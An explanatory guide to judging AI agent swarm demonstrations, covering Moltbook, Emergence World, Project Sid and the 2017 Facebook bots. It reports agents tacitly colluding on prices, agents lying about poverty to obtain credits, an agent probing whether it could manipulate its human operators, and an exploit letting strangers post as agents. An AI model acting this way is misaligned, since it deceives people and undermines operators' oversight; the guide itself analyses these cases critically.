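# How to judge demonstrations of AI agent swarms

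## What a swarm demonstration is and what gets claimed for it

A swarm demonstration is a public display of many AI agents working together, presented in a research paper, a company's blog post or a website open to visitors. The agents may write software, live in a simulated town or post on a social network. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a town of 25 agents, a Minecraft world with up to 1,000, and a social media simulator that supports up to a million. In the simulator, only some of the agents are active at any moment and some of their actions don't involve a language model, so the number of agents is weak evidence on its own.

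People cite swarm demonstrations as evidence that agents can replace a software team, that machine societies form by themselves, or that agents will conspire. Which of these conclusions a demonstration supports depends mostly on details that videos and headlines leave out.

### Agents, harnesses and swarms

An agent is a language model run in a loop that can take actions with tools (run a command, open a web page, send a message) and see their results. The model itself only takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its prompts, tools, memory and limits. At each turn, the harness sends the model a prompt, carries out any tool request in the reply and adds the result to the next prompt.

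The harness, the software around the model, can matter as much as the model itself. In one benchmark that van Duijn and colleagues review, agents played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which every move requires reasoning about what a partner believes. GPT-4-turbo, now an old model, reached about half the maximum score when the harness made it reason explicitly about its partner and verify its moves. Without those steps, it made fatal errors in every trial. Anyone who saw only the better games would have credited the model with an ability that came partly from the harness.

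Agents usually run in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to limit what they can reach and affect. A swarm is many agents working at once in a shared setting, with or without a leader. The word comes from older research on flocks and ant colonies, which studied how simple agents together produce patterns that no single agent could reason out. The comparison is awkward because language models, unlike ants, can draw on thousands of descriptions of teams, towns and markets in their training data.

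The agents in a swarm can affect one another by sending messages, leaving files in a shared folder, or changing a world that the others observe. Some swarms also have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to subagents, which may never have contact with one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a typical arrangement without a leader. In it, 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine, shared a forum and received the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was new and valid.

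Agents that cannot talk to each other may still be in contact through a channel that is easy to overlook. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods in a pricing game, all buying at the same wholesale price. When they had a private back-channel, they had explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. When the experimenters removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny through the public board that listed them.

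A large group of agents is not necessarily a society. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, take up a complaint from the older field of multi-agent systems that many of the new systems are closer to distributed applications than to groups of autonomous agents. Anthropic draws a similar distinction. Its agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with a defined input and output, but they have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers. An orchestrator with fifty subagents may be impressive software but provide very little evidence about how peers behave.

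### Four sources of coordination

Suppose three agents receive a three-chapter manual to translate. An hour later, the log shows that each agent translated one chapter and none duplicated another's work. At least four different sequences of events could have produced that log.

The division might be scripted behaviour, which program code or a person fixes regardless of what the model would have chosen. It might be prompted behaviour, which the agents' instructions, roles or rules ask for or strongly suggest. It might be trained coordination, which the models learned in training, including habits absorbed from human writing and deliberate practice in teams. Or it might be emergent coordination, which arises from the agents' interaction and which no code, person or prompt specified.

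| Source | Why the agents took different chapters | What would undo the division |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | A program sent one chapter to each agent | Rewriting the program |
| Prompted | The instructions told the agents to agree on a split before starting | Deleting that instruction |
| Trained | The instructions mention only the manual and a shared folder, but the model's developer had rewarded it for splitting work with copies of itself, so each agent announces a chapter | Swapping in a model without that training |
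| Emergent | Nobody wrote or trained a rule for splitting work; each agent, starting a little after the last, found drafts in the folder and moved on to a chapter that had none | Giving each agent a private folder |

Private folders would probably disrupt the division of work in the prompted and trained versions too, since those agents also need to see one another's announcements. Cutting a channel can show that the agents influenced one another, but finding out where the tendency to divide the work came from takes a different test.

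Real systems rarely fit a single row of the table. *AgentVerse*, a 2023 system that van Duijn and colleagues discuss, takes its agents through four scripted stages, from recruiting experts to evaluating the result. Yet agents also offered help that the design did not call for, and conformed when others criticised them. The textbook therefore treats assigned roles and emergence as two ends of a spectrum. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) is near the emergence end. It tests whether roles appear when nobody assigns any, and contrasts this with frameworks such as MetaGPT and ChatDev, whose detailed prompts give agents jobs in a simulated software company.

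Prompts can also contribute to behavior that qualifies as collective under a statistical test. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of agents play a guessing game without direct communication. Groups in the control condition showed strong patterns over time but little coordinated alignment across agents. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them, and Riedl concludes that prompt design can steer a group from an aggregate to a collective.

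Training also affects how agents work together, sometimes unexpectedly. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes training models to serve as subagents helped make its agents defer to one another when they coordinated without being asked to in 2026. An Anthropic test offers weaker evidence. Swarms built a fantasy game under three prompts, one that left the agents to form teams, one that prescribed the types of team, and one that appointed a chief executive. The choice of model affected the results much more than the choice of prompt. In swarms of 80, two older models opened 876 and 980 proposed code changes and completed few of them, while newer models completed most of theirs. This suggests that the difference came from the models themselves, though general competence could explain it as easily as training in teamwork.

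"Emergent" is also used more loosely to mean little more than "surprising to the people who built it". But a builder who forgot a line in the prompt can be surprised by scripted or prompted behaviour. Philosophers have a narrower notion called weak emergence. Under Mark Bedau's 1997 definition, a large-scale pattern is weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale rules and the outside conditions but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. By that definition, even a fully scripted system can have emergent patterns, as simple cellular automata do, so showing weak emergence would not establish who or what specified the coordination.

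### What a demonstration can be used to claim

The same log can serve as evidence for claims of very different strength. From weakest to strongest:

1. It happened once. This needs a complete and authentic record, including the prompts and any human interventions, and it needs a look at the world as well as the transcript. Anthropic's engineers give the example of a flight-booking agent that announces a successful booking: the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Agents that announce a division of labour may likewise not have divided anything.

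2. It happens often. This needs repeated runs, a run being one complete execution from the starting state, and a count of all of them, including the dull ones. If a behaviour appears in the only run anyone made, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true rate stretches from 2.5% to 100%. Ten appearances in ten runs raise the lower end to about 69%, provided nobody picked the runs for their results. The spread can be wide in practice. Anthropic set three copies of a model to rewrite the same program in three different languages, 120 times for each model tested. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce; with two older models, most ended by force or never settled. One run from either group would make a persuasive and misleading film.

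3. Interaction caused it. Frequency is no help here, because copies of one model may do the same thing in the same situation without any contact. The claim needs an ablation, a rerun with one component removed, such as the message channel. Where a rerun is impossible, a null model can stand in: a calculation or simulation of how the data would look if the agents did not coordinate.

4. The group can do what separate agents cannot. This needs an independent-agent baseline, meaning the same number of agents, or the same computing budget, with no contact between them. Beating a single query to a single model is not enough, as van Duijn and colleagues point out, since a team may win through its extra computation or through better prompts embedded in its roles.

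5. It will happen in ordinary use. This needs variation in the models, tasks and prompts, under the permissions and safeguards that real users have, and preferably records from real deployments. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and will not all run on the same company's models.

The order is rough. The fifth claim can hold while the fourth fails, because a harmful behaviour can be common in ordinary use even if the group achieves nothing that separate agents could not. A single log that supports the first claim does not justify accepting the fifth.

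### The Facebook negotiation bots of 2017

An early example of that slide predates language-model agents. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of chatbots at Facebook to bargain over books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own hidden values for the items, and both earned nothing if they failed to agree. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. The researchers then improved them by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns reward. The reward was the value of the deal.

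The supposed secret language takes up very little of the paper. During reinforcement learning, the researchers updated only one bot and kept its partner fixed, because updating both "led to divergence from human language". They also mixed in regular training on the human dialogues. The language drifted because a bot earned points for a good deal and none for good English. In an interview at the time, quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that saying "the" five times might come to mean wanting five copies of an item.

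By the end of July, NDTV's *Facebook Shuts Down AI System After Bots Create Language Humans Can't Understand* had reported that the company acted because "things got out of hand". Lewis told Snopes that there had been no panic and that the project was still running. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it changed the training and stopped the experiments in which the English had degraded. In a post reported by the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Batra objected that changing an experiment's parameters is not the same as shutting down AI.

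Corrections of the alarm can also go too far. The drift was real, and Facebook had announced in June, before the alarm, that the bots "developed their own language for negotiating". The first claim in the list above therefore stands. The third is plausible, since drift appeared when two bots learned from each other and the researchers contained it by holding one of them fixed. But they also added the human dialogues, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fixing one bot, and the Facebook paper does not report how often the drift occurred or how far it went. On the fourth claim, *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) describes the shorthand as the most efficient way for the bots to negotiate, but the Facebook paper does not compare deals struck in shorthand with deals struck in English. The experiment also provides no evidence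 about ordinary use.

The code words also have a mixed source. Nobody scripted them or asked for them in a prompt, but they arose between two learners through training. That explanation doesn't apply to Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that revived the comparison in 2026, because, as Kahn notes, the models there had finished training and were learning nothing new from their exchanges.

### The order of the checks

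The first checks require only reading, which takes less work than rerunning a demonstration. They start with which words and actions people wrote, which is enough to discount some of the best-known Moltbook posts. The next check is what the set-up supplied. This matters most in simulated worlds such as Emergence World, where the rules and prompts may contain much of the society that later appears. Later checks compare the swarm with separate agents on the same budget, and the swarm with and without the channels through which its agents influence each other. If the agents agree, another check is whether they reached agreement together or brought it with them from shared training. These checks help with the hardest case, the OpenAI agents of 2026, which coordinated without anyone asking them to. The last question is how far a result generalises, because the answer depends on where the behaviour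 came from. Prompted behaviour carries over to other systems that use the same prompt, while trained behaviour carries over to other uses of the same model.

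## Find out how much of the behaviour people wrote

Moltbook is a forum for AI agents that Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. It looks like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic communities called submolts, and people are only supposed to watch. Within days, people were sharing screenshots of agents claiming consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, declaring humanity obsolete and planning a private language. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity".

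Most people who shared the screenshots assumed that agents had come up with the posts. Whether the agents had depends on who could post and what their owners had told them.

### How a post reached the site

Most of the agents used OpenClaw, an open-source harness that runs on the owner's computer and wakes the agent on a schedule called the heartbeat. To put an agent on Moltbook, its owner installed an instruction file from the site. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent then downloaded a checklist from Moltbook at regular intervals and worked through it, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

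Moltbook's server received each post as an ordinary web request containing text and a key, a secret string that identified the account. The server could check the key, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes as "an agent's proof of identity", but not whether an agent or a person had written the text. An owner could type a message and send it under the agent's name with a single command.

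For a few days strangers could do the same. The security company Wiz reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that the site's web pages contained a credential that opened the whole database, because nobody had switched on the rules limiting what the credential could reach. The database held the keys of about 1.5 million agents, and anyone who copied a key could post and send messages as that agent. Visitors could also rewrite existing posts without a key, which Wiz confirmed by editing one. Moltbook closed the last hole at 01:00 UTC on 1 February, a little over three hours after Wiz first contacted it. Wiz didn't show that forgery was common, but it was easy enough that an account name is poor evidence of who wrote a post during the site's first four days.

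Moltbook later tried to keep people out by requiring accounts, from 25 February, to solve a mathematical puzzle before a post became visible. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the weeks before and after. The share of posts with verified status fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, while the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other accounts at the same time, so the puzzle may not have caused the rise, but it clearly did not stop the spam. A correct answer shows that the sender has access to a language model, but not that the model wrote the post, because a person can give the puzzle to a chatbot and then post their own words.

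### How many people stood behind the agents

Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind the 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, but that average doesn't describe the typical owner. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of interactions on the site, links 2,328 agents to Schlicht's own X account, which he used for maintenance and testing, and no more than four to any other. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agent profiles had more than one agent. Wiz noted that a simple program could register millions of accounts, so many of the 1.5 million were probably never used. About 120,000 accounts posted anything in the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues studied.

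Zerhoudi and colleagues go too far in concluding that there were no bot farms. One person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked ones had a default picture and no biography. In data collected up to 5 February, the management researcher Ning Li found that four accounts had written 32.4% of all comments, nearly all on a single day (*The Moltbook Illusion*, 2026). When two of the four commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. That looks like the work of one script, although the comments were more varied than average, which Li concedes is evidence against a single operator.

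### Li's method: the timing of posts

Nobody outside the site could see what owners typed to their agents, so Li looked for traces of it in the timestamps. Li expected an agent on a heartbeat to post at fairly even intervals, and an agent prompted by its owner to post at irregular ones.

For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between successive posts by their mean. This coefficient of variation measures how uneven the gaps are relative to their average length. Gaps of 30, 30, 31 and 29 minutes have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the coefficient is about 0.02. Gaps of 2, 95, 11 and 240 minutes have a mean of 87 and a standard deviation of about 95, so the coefficient is about 1.1. Li left out comments because an agent may comment in reaction to a mention at any time. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as influenced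 by a person.

Only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, out of 55,932 in total, could be classified. Of these, 15.3% were classified as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. People discussing Moltbook widely quoted the first two percentages, usually without mentioning that they leave out 82% of the accounts.

Li then used the outage after the security breach as a test. Moltbook had gone offline and cancelled every key, so each owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. Li expected accounts with an attentive person behind them to return first. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall.

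Finally, Li searched for the earliest post in each of six viral episodes, examined the timing of its author's posts, and measured how far the topic's share of posts fell after the outage.

| Episode | Timing of the first author | Fall in share after the outage | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably started by a person |
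| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Hostility to humans | In between (0.88) | 7.2-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 3.9-fold | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret languages | Unknown | 1.6-fold | Unclear |

Li concludes that the famous episodes were overwhelmingly human-driven, and that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

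### How far the method can be trusted

The finding about first authors is weaker than it sounds because Li could classify only four of them. Among all classifiable accounts, 84.7% did not look autonomous. If timing had nothing to do with starting a viral episode, the chance that none of the four would look autonomous would be 0.847 to the fourth power, or about 51%.

The drops in these topics after the outage don't show whether people or agents were behind them either. Talk of "my human" fell more steeply than three of the four episodes that Li attributes to people, yet Li traces that phrase to Moltbook's instruction file, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". All these topics might also have faded because the novelty wore off, or because the mix of accounts changed, as more than 37,000 new accounts began posting in the later part of Li's study.

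Li's account of the outage has several problems. Li reports that irregular accounts came back first. Elsewhere, Li says the autonomous share jumped from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% just after the restart because heartbeat agents resumed before people did. These claims cannot both be right, and the second doesn't account for the cancelled keys. Li also says throughout that the outage lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the methods are 68 hours apart. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

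The outage could also have made agents that post on a regular schedule look human. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, ten times before a 44-hour shutdown and ten times after it. It has eighteen gaps of 4 hours and one of 44, which gives a coefficient of variation of about 1.5, well inside Li's human-influenced range. Li removed gaps shorter than one second but mentions no correction for the outage. The schedule was disrupted again on 5 February, when Moltbook's checklist changed the check-in interval from four hours to 30 minutes, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. An agent that followed the checklist exactly and posted at every check would have twelve four-hour gaps in the two days before the change and 48 half-hour gaps in the day after, which gives a coefficient of about 1.2.

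#### Irregular timing does not prove that a person wrote the posts

The philosopher Holly Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, lists ordinary reasons an agent might act off schedule: another account mentions it, the site limits its requests and it retries, its owner's laptop shuts down, or the owner's credit with the model provider runs out. An agent may also wake on time and decide not to post. Agents running on computers that sleep at night might also explain why activity peaked during American and European business hours. Earlier work cited in *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) took that peak to mean that people were often triggering the posts.

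Irregular activity can be a very misleading sign of human involvement. Zerhoudi and colleagues timed the 100 most active accounts that were still running at the end of their study, and 99 had irregular gaps. These accounts were obviously programs. One performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The comparison with Li is imperfect because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments as well as posts, but automated accounts can clearly work in bursts.

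Lewis examines one such account, eudaemon_0, which wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days. Two of them, each over 700 characters long, arrived less than a thousandth of a second apart, so no one was typing them. Moltbook still suspended the account temporarily after it failed a test meant to catch people posing as agents.

Lewis's data may bear on the first row of the table. Li does not name the account that began the talk of consciousness, but describes its post as a discussion of error correction across several fields, too sophisticated for "an untrained system". That fits "Error Correction is Everywhere", a post by an agent called Dominus. On the same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one. If Dominus is the right account, the supposed human origin of the consciousness episode was a program posting automatically. Its owner may still have suggested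 the subject, but Li's argument from style fails because any current model can write such a post.

#### Regular timing does not exclude an owner's prompt

An account with perfectly regular timing can still be following a person's detailed instructions. For the experiment in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers put their own agents on Moltbook, woke them every 20 minutes and had them follow a seven-step protocol the researchers had written. They also restarted some sessions by hand when a server ran short of resources, which made the timing less regular though nobody changed the content.

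Timing can at best show when somebody intervened, and is little help in finding out what they did. Writing an agent's post is very different from directing the agent. If a person typed the post, the behaviour was scripted, because the model had no part in it. Behaviour is prompted if the owner only asked for a post about religion, since the agent may still have come up with the crustaceans and prophets itself.

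| What the owner does | Likely timing | Source of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Types a post and sends it with the agent's key | Irregular | Scripted |
| Has a program send out finished posts every hour | Regular | Scripted |
| Tells the agent to write about religion now | Irregular | Prompted |
| Writes "you are a prophet" in a file the agent reads at each heartbeat | Regular | Prompted |
| Leaves the agent alone but turns the computer off at night | Irregular | Something other than the owner |

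Lewis's study includes a good example of behaviour that people only partly wrote. An agent called AI-Noon served a Muslim household, and its harness included Sufi teachings and prayer reminders. It introduced other agents to *isnad*, the chain of narrators by which Islamic scholars judge whether a saying of the Prophet is authentic, and compared this to error correction. eudaemon_0, whose job was to build a security tool for its owner, began applying the idea to software that agents download. The word eventually appeared in 4,618 posts and comments by other accounts. People had set both agents' interests, but nothing in the archive suggests that anyone planned the combination or its spread, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the behaviour as human-written.

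Several of the viral posts deserve no weight, but mostly for reasons other than timing. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, traced some of the most shared screenshots to accounts marketing a product and found that others showed posts that never existed on the site. It is still unknown how much the owners contributed to the remaining episodes, including the religion.

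### What the archives contain apart from the viral posts

Researchers have since collected most of what was posted on Moltbook, and most of it is dull. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. In 85.6% of the threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and 91.4% of authors never commented in their own threads. One submolt held 63% of all posts, and about two thirds of its content was automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found similarly little interaction. They report that 65.6% of posts drew no comments, and only 2.9% of the pairs of agents in contact commented on each other's posts.

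Plotting against humans was a small part of this. Brach and colleagues collected 232,000 posts from the first twelve days, and a classifier found that anger was the main emotion in 63 of them and fear in 258. Posts can be unpleasant without sounding angry or fearful, though. Zerhoudi and colleagues labelled 17.3% of the items they classified as manipulative, a category that groups flattery and appeals to fear with anti-human rhetoric. Ten accounts produced a fifth of the items they judged toxic, manipulative or malicious.

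Much of the agents' activity followed Moltbook's own files. When the site capped what new accounts could do in their first 24 hours, the average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. When a new checklist included an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while", daily posts fell by 48%. Neither comparison had a control group, and Moltbook's volume varied widely anyway, but the first drop was large and was in exactly the activity the cap restricted. Agents mostly ignored advice to upvote good posts when it was in a reference document, and after it was added to the checklist, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

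The agents' descriptions of themselves predicted little about what they posted. Feng and colleagues compared each post and comment with its author's stated persona, using a threshold for a match that 5% of random pairings would meet. Only 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments met it. Reading an agent's profile is therefore usually no help in finding out what its owner had it do.

Feng and colleagues also found behaviour that looks more social. When token messages flooded the site, agents in 90 submolts unrelated to cryptocurrency discussed them in 886 posts, about a third of which were complaints. The agents also seemed to post more after a popular post, but this measure compares how many posts each agent made before and after its most upvoted one. An agent whose most upvoted post came early would show the same increase without responding to votes.

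The agents worked together badly, at least by the one measure available. In March 2026, Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, searched *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a public record of the site, for joint efforts. They counted a technical thread as a joint effort if it had at least three agents and five comments and lasted at least half an hour. Of 60,045 technical threads, 164 qualified. Yee and Koh scored the quality of each from 0 to 1, with 0.30 for containing code, 0.30 for the length and tone of the comments, 0.20 for tests and 0.20 for code that Python can parse. Only about eleven of the 164 threads (6.7%) reached 0.5.

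The average joint effort scored 0.88 standard deviations below threads of similar length by a single agent, which is a large gap. Yee and Koh warn that several agents may gather around harder problems, which would make the comparison unfair to the groups. Their scoring also gives a thread that solves a problem in plain words at most 0.30, so it fails however good the answer is. Nobody gave the groups and the single agents the same task, so the result shows that productive teamwork was rare on Moltbook, not that agents work worse in groups.

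Some later research still takes the site's description of itself at face value. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) came out in May, three months after Wiz had shown that anyone could post, yet it cites a literature in which Moltbook offers an "objective, uninfluenced view" of autonomous systems. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more careful. Its researchers state that they did not check whether all the accounts were non-human, and they limit their conclusions to text that looks as if an agent wrote it.

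### What to request from a demonstrator

Most of the uncertainty about Moltbook exists because the relevant records are only on the owners' computers. A company or laboratory that runs its own demonstration has all the equivalent records and can share them.

**Full logs** should cover every run and every agent, including failed runs and deleted messages. They should record each action's timestamp and trigger, whether a scheduled wake-up, a message from another agent, or a command from a person. Otherwise, readers have to guess the triggers from the gaps between posts. The logs should also show whether each message came from a model or another program, because a valid key doesn't show which one produced it.

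A request for **prompts** should cover everything the model read before it acted, not just the instruction typed on the day. On OpenClaw that means the personality file, the stored memories, the harness's default templates and the site's checklist. One current default template includes the line "You're becoming someone", so an agent that reflects on its identity may be responding to that prompt. Files change during a demonstration, so each version needs a date. Zerhoudi and colleagues had to reconstruct the versions of Moltbook's files from 41 snapshots in a public web archive.

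A **record of human interventions** should list restarts, edits, deleted posts, private hints and changes of model, with the time and reason for each. Restarting a crashed server is usually harmless, but restarting a run because the agents were boring is a way of choosing the result. If the demonstrator says nobody intervened, it helps to ask who could have and whether the system would have recorded it.

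The 63 angry posts in the collection by Brach and colleagues would fill a long and alarming slideshow, but they make up only 0.03% of the posts. A demonstrator should say how many posts or runs the highlights came from, who picked them, what rule they used, and whether the rule existed before anyone saw the output. A random sample of the same size, shown next to the highlights, takes a few minutes to produce and gives a much better idea of what the agents usually did.

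## Read what the simulated world and its prompts supply

Simulated towns often have the records that Moltbook lacks, because a research team builds the whole town and may publish its prompts. Those prompts describe each agent's character, surroundings, needs and past, and they supply nearly all the information the agents have.

An agent's assigned role can explicitly include a behaviour. Agents are also limited to the actions the simulation provides, so they can't commit arson unless it gives them a way to set fires. Survival rules give agents reasons to trade, beg or steal. Researchers sometimes give one agent a goal to pursue. Memory determines whether a quarrel can continue after the conversation in which it started. Behaviour that these parts of the setup encourage counts as prompted, and the rest is what the agents added.

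### Smallville and Project Sid

People mostly remember Smallville, the town of 25 agents in *Generative Agents* by Park and colleagues (2023), for its Valentine's Day party, which was the researchers' idea. Each agent began with a short biography as its first memories, and Isabella's included a wish to hold a party on 14 February at the café she ran. Another agent, Maria, had a crush on Klaus from the start.

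The agents organized the rest themselves. Isabella invited customers, the news spread to 13 of the 25 agents within two days, and Maria asked Klaus to come. Five of the twelve invited agents turned up. The researchers would presumably have made attendance higher if they had scripted it. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) correctly reports that a researcher suggested the party and the agents then asked each other out. The model's training probably contributed as well. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for the party, even a Shakespeare reading, and Park and colleagues thought training had made the agents too cooperative.

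Project Sid, which the start-up Altera ran in Minecraft in 2024, is remembered for agents that developed jobs, taxes and a religion. Of these, the jobs were most plausibly the agents' own work. About 30 agents shared the goal of surviving and building an efficient village, and they settled into farming, guarding or engineering though nobody had assigned those jobs. When the researchers removed the modules that let agents keep track of each other, the agents did not settle into lasting jobs.

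The researchers supplied much more of the tax and religion results. They wrote a constitution with a 20% tax, announced each collection, and planted three influencers to argue for or against the tax. The agents supplied their responses to the arguments, and they paid less after the anti-tax side got the law changed. For the religion, the researchers placed 20 priests of Pastafarianism, a joke faith devoted to a Flying Spaghetti Monster, among 500 agents and gave them a strong wish to convert others. They tracked its spread by searching the agents' conversations for words such as "Pastafarian" and "spaghetti", which would also count an agent who was complaining about the priests. Project Sid is decent evidence that ideas spread through a group of agents, but not that agents invent taxation or religion.

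### What happened in Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the most widely reported town simulation since then. The researchers ran five towns of ten agents each for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth used all four. The agents had more than 120 tools, including ones for punching, intimidating, stealing and setting fire to buildings.

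Each agent's energy fell constantly, and an agent that ran out died. Recharging cost credits. Agents started with three credits and could earn more in regular contests, where they voted on who had achieved the most. They could also propose laws at the town hall, and a law needed 70% support to pass.

| Town | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
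| Claude | 0 | 10 | 32 |
| Gemini | 683 | 10 | 12 |
| Grok | 183 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 or 237 | 3 | 15 |

The crime totals come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's web account. It gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent adds up to 237. They define a crime as a successful use of the tools for punching, stealing or arson, which excludes intimidation, yet their breakdown includes at least one threat. They also give two different counts, 28 and 56, for the fires set by Flora, the mixed town's worst arsonist. These discrepancies don't change which towns were violent, but they make the exact numbers unreliable.

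Gizmodo's *Researchers Put AI Models in Charge of a Simulated Society* complained that the experiment didn't seem to define crime. In the Claude town, 98% of individual votes were cast in favour of proposals, which the article misreported as 98% of proposals passing.

A count of tool calls also misses lying. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' claims of poverty against the credit ledger. The Claude town, which had recorded zero crimes, had 18 false claims, more than any other town. An agent would say that it had no credits and would soon shut down when it still had some. There were fewer than 18 separate lies, because the same plea to five neighbours counts five times.

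*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) paired Grok's crimes with its extinction in the headline, but the crime rate alone does not explain the extinction. Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote to remove them, so punches could not kill. By the company's figures, the Grok and Gemini towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, yet all ten Gemini agents survived.

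In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) examined the released logs and concluded that the deaths appeared to come from lack of energy. Some agents had stopped recharging even though they had credits left. The Grok town's extinction therefore looks more like a failure to recharge often enough than a civil war.

### The prompts invited both the crime and the laws

Every agent had to maintain an Influence score. It could write good blog posts or get laws passed, but it could also "assert social dominance through physical interactions (punch, intimidate, kiss, flirt, hug)", an option followed by a warning that physical violence was criminal. The prompt listed theft among the things an agent could do with credits, with a warning that it was illegal and risky. The description of the arson tool reserved it for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos",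 which, to a model playing a character, reads like an instruction on how to act the part.

Akkil and colleagues included these tools to create moral dilemmas. They also write that agents received explicit bans on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. The prompts they reproduce label the first three as criminal but contain no comparable ban on lying or hoarding, and the five founding articles of the constitution prohibit none of these acts. Agents could file complaints at the police station, but according to Hyland-Wood and colleagues the complaints had no effect. Influence had no effect either, although the agents could not have known that at the start.

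The roles went further in encouraging conflict. Although the company lists Anchor as a "conflict mediator", the agent was instructed "You manufacture productive conflict", with physical confrontations among the suggested methods. Flora, the resource strategist, was told to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals", and Blackbox, the intelligence specialist, was told to "take what you can". In the Grok town's published log, the violence begins with Blackbox punching Anchor, who punches back within the minute.

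The peaceful Claude town also followed its prompts. Flora, whose role called for taxes and penalties on inaction, proposed an Inaction Tax on the first day. The founding constitution required proof for every claim of discovery, and the town adopted a falsifiability standard. Another agent, Kade, was assigned to make public bets, and the town legislated on accountability for wagers. The agents drafted the laws themselves, and passing 32 articles took some cooperation. But if crimes suggested by the prompts don't count as spontaneous, most of these laws don't either.

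The stranger episodes look different next to the prompts as well:

- Shaastra reports that two agents fell in love. The prompt told agents in capital letters to use physical interactions such as kissing and flirting, and "romantic partner" was one of the relationship labels on offer.
- The agent Mira tested whether posts on the town billboard could manipulate the human operators, which Emergence AI presents as an awareness it had not explicitly programmed. Mira's role was to run social experiments and spread "strategic information", and every agent read that it was an AI and that there were secrets to uncover beyond the town. Choosing the humans as subjects does seem to have been Mira's own addition.
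- Mira later cast the deciding vote for its own removal. According to Verdict, the company called this the first recorded case of an agent choosing to self-terminate. The designers had supplied a procedure for voting agents out of existence, but nothing in the published prompts suggests voting for one's own removal.

The prompts don't explain everything, because the model clearly made a large difference to how agents responded to them. The Claude agents read the same roles, the same line about social dominance and the same tool descriptions for 15 days without punching or robbing anyone or burning anything. In the mixed town, Anchor, which ran on Gemini, committed only 3 of the 237 crimes. But the experiment can't show how violent any of the towns would have been without prompts that invited violence.

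The original engine isn't public, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from the released prompts and logs and ran it with a newer Grok model. In their second study, Anchor committed 827 of the 917 crimes (90%), and the other nine agents rarely offended. "A society descended into violence" is a poor description of a town where one role commits nearly all the crime.

Two things weaken this result somewhat. The researchers were testing a rule-enforcement product they had designed, and they had adjusted the town until it was violent enough for the test, partly by rewarding crime. Violence was also more widespread in the original Grok town, where five agents offended on the first day. Still, the result shows that one paragraph of role text can account for most of a town's crime.

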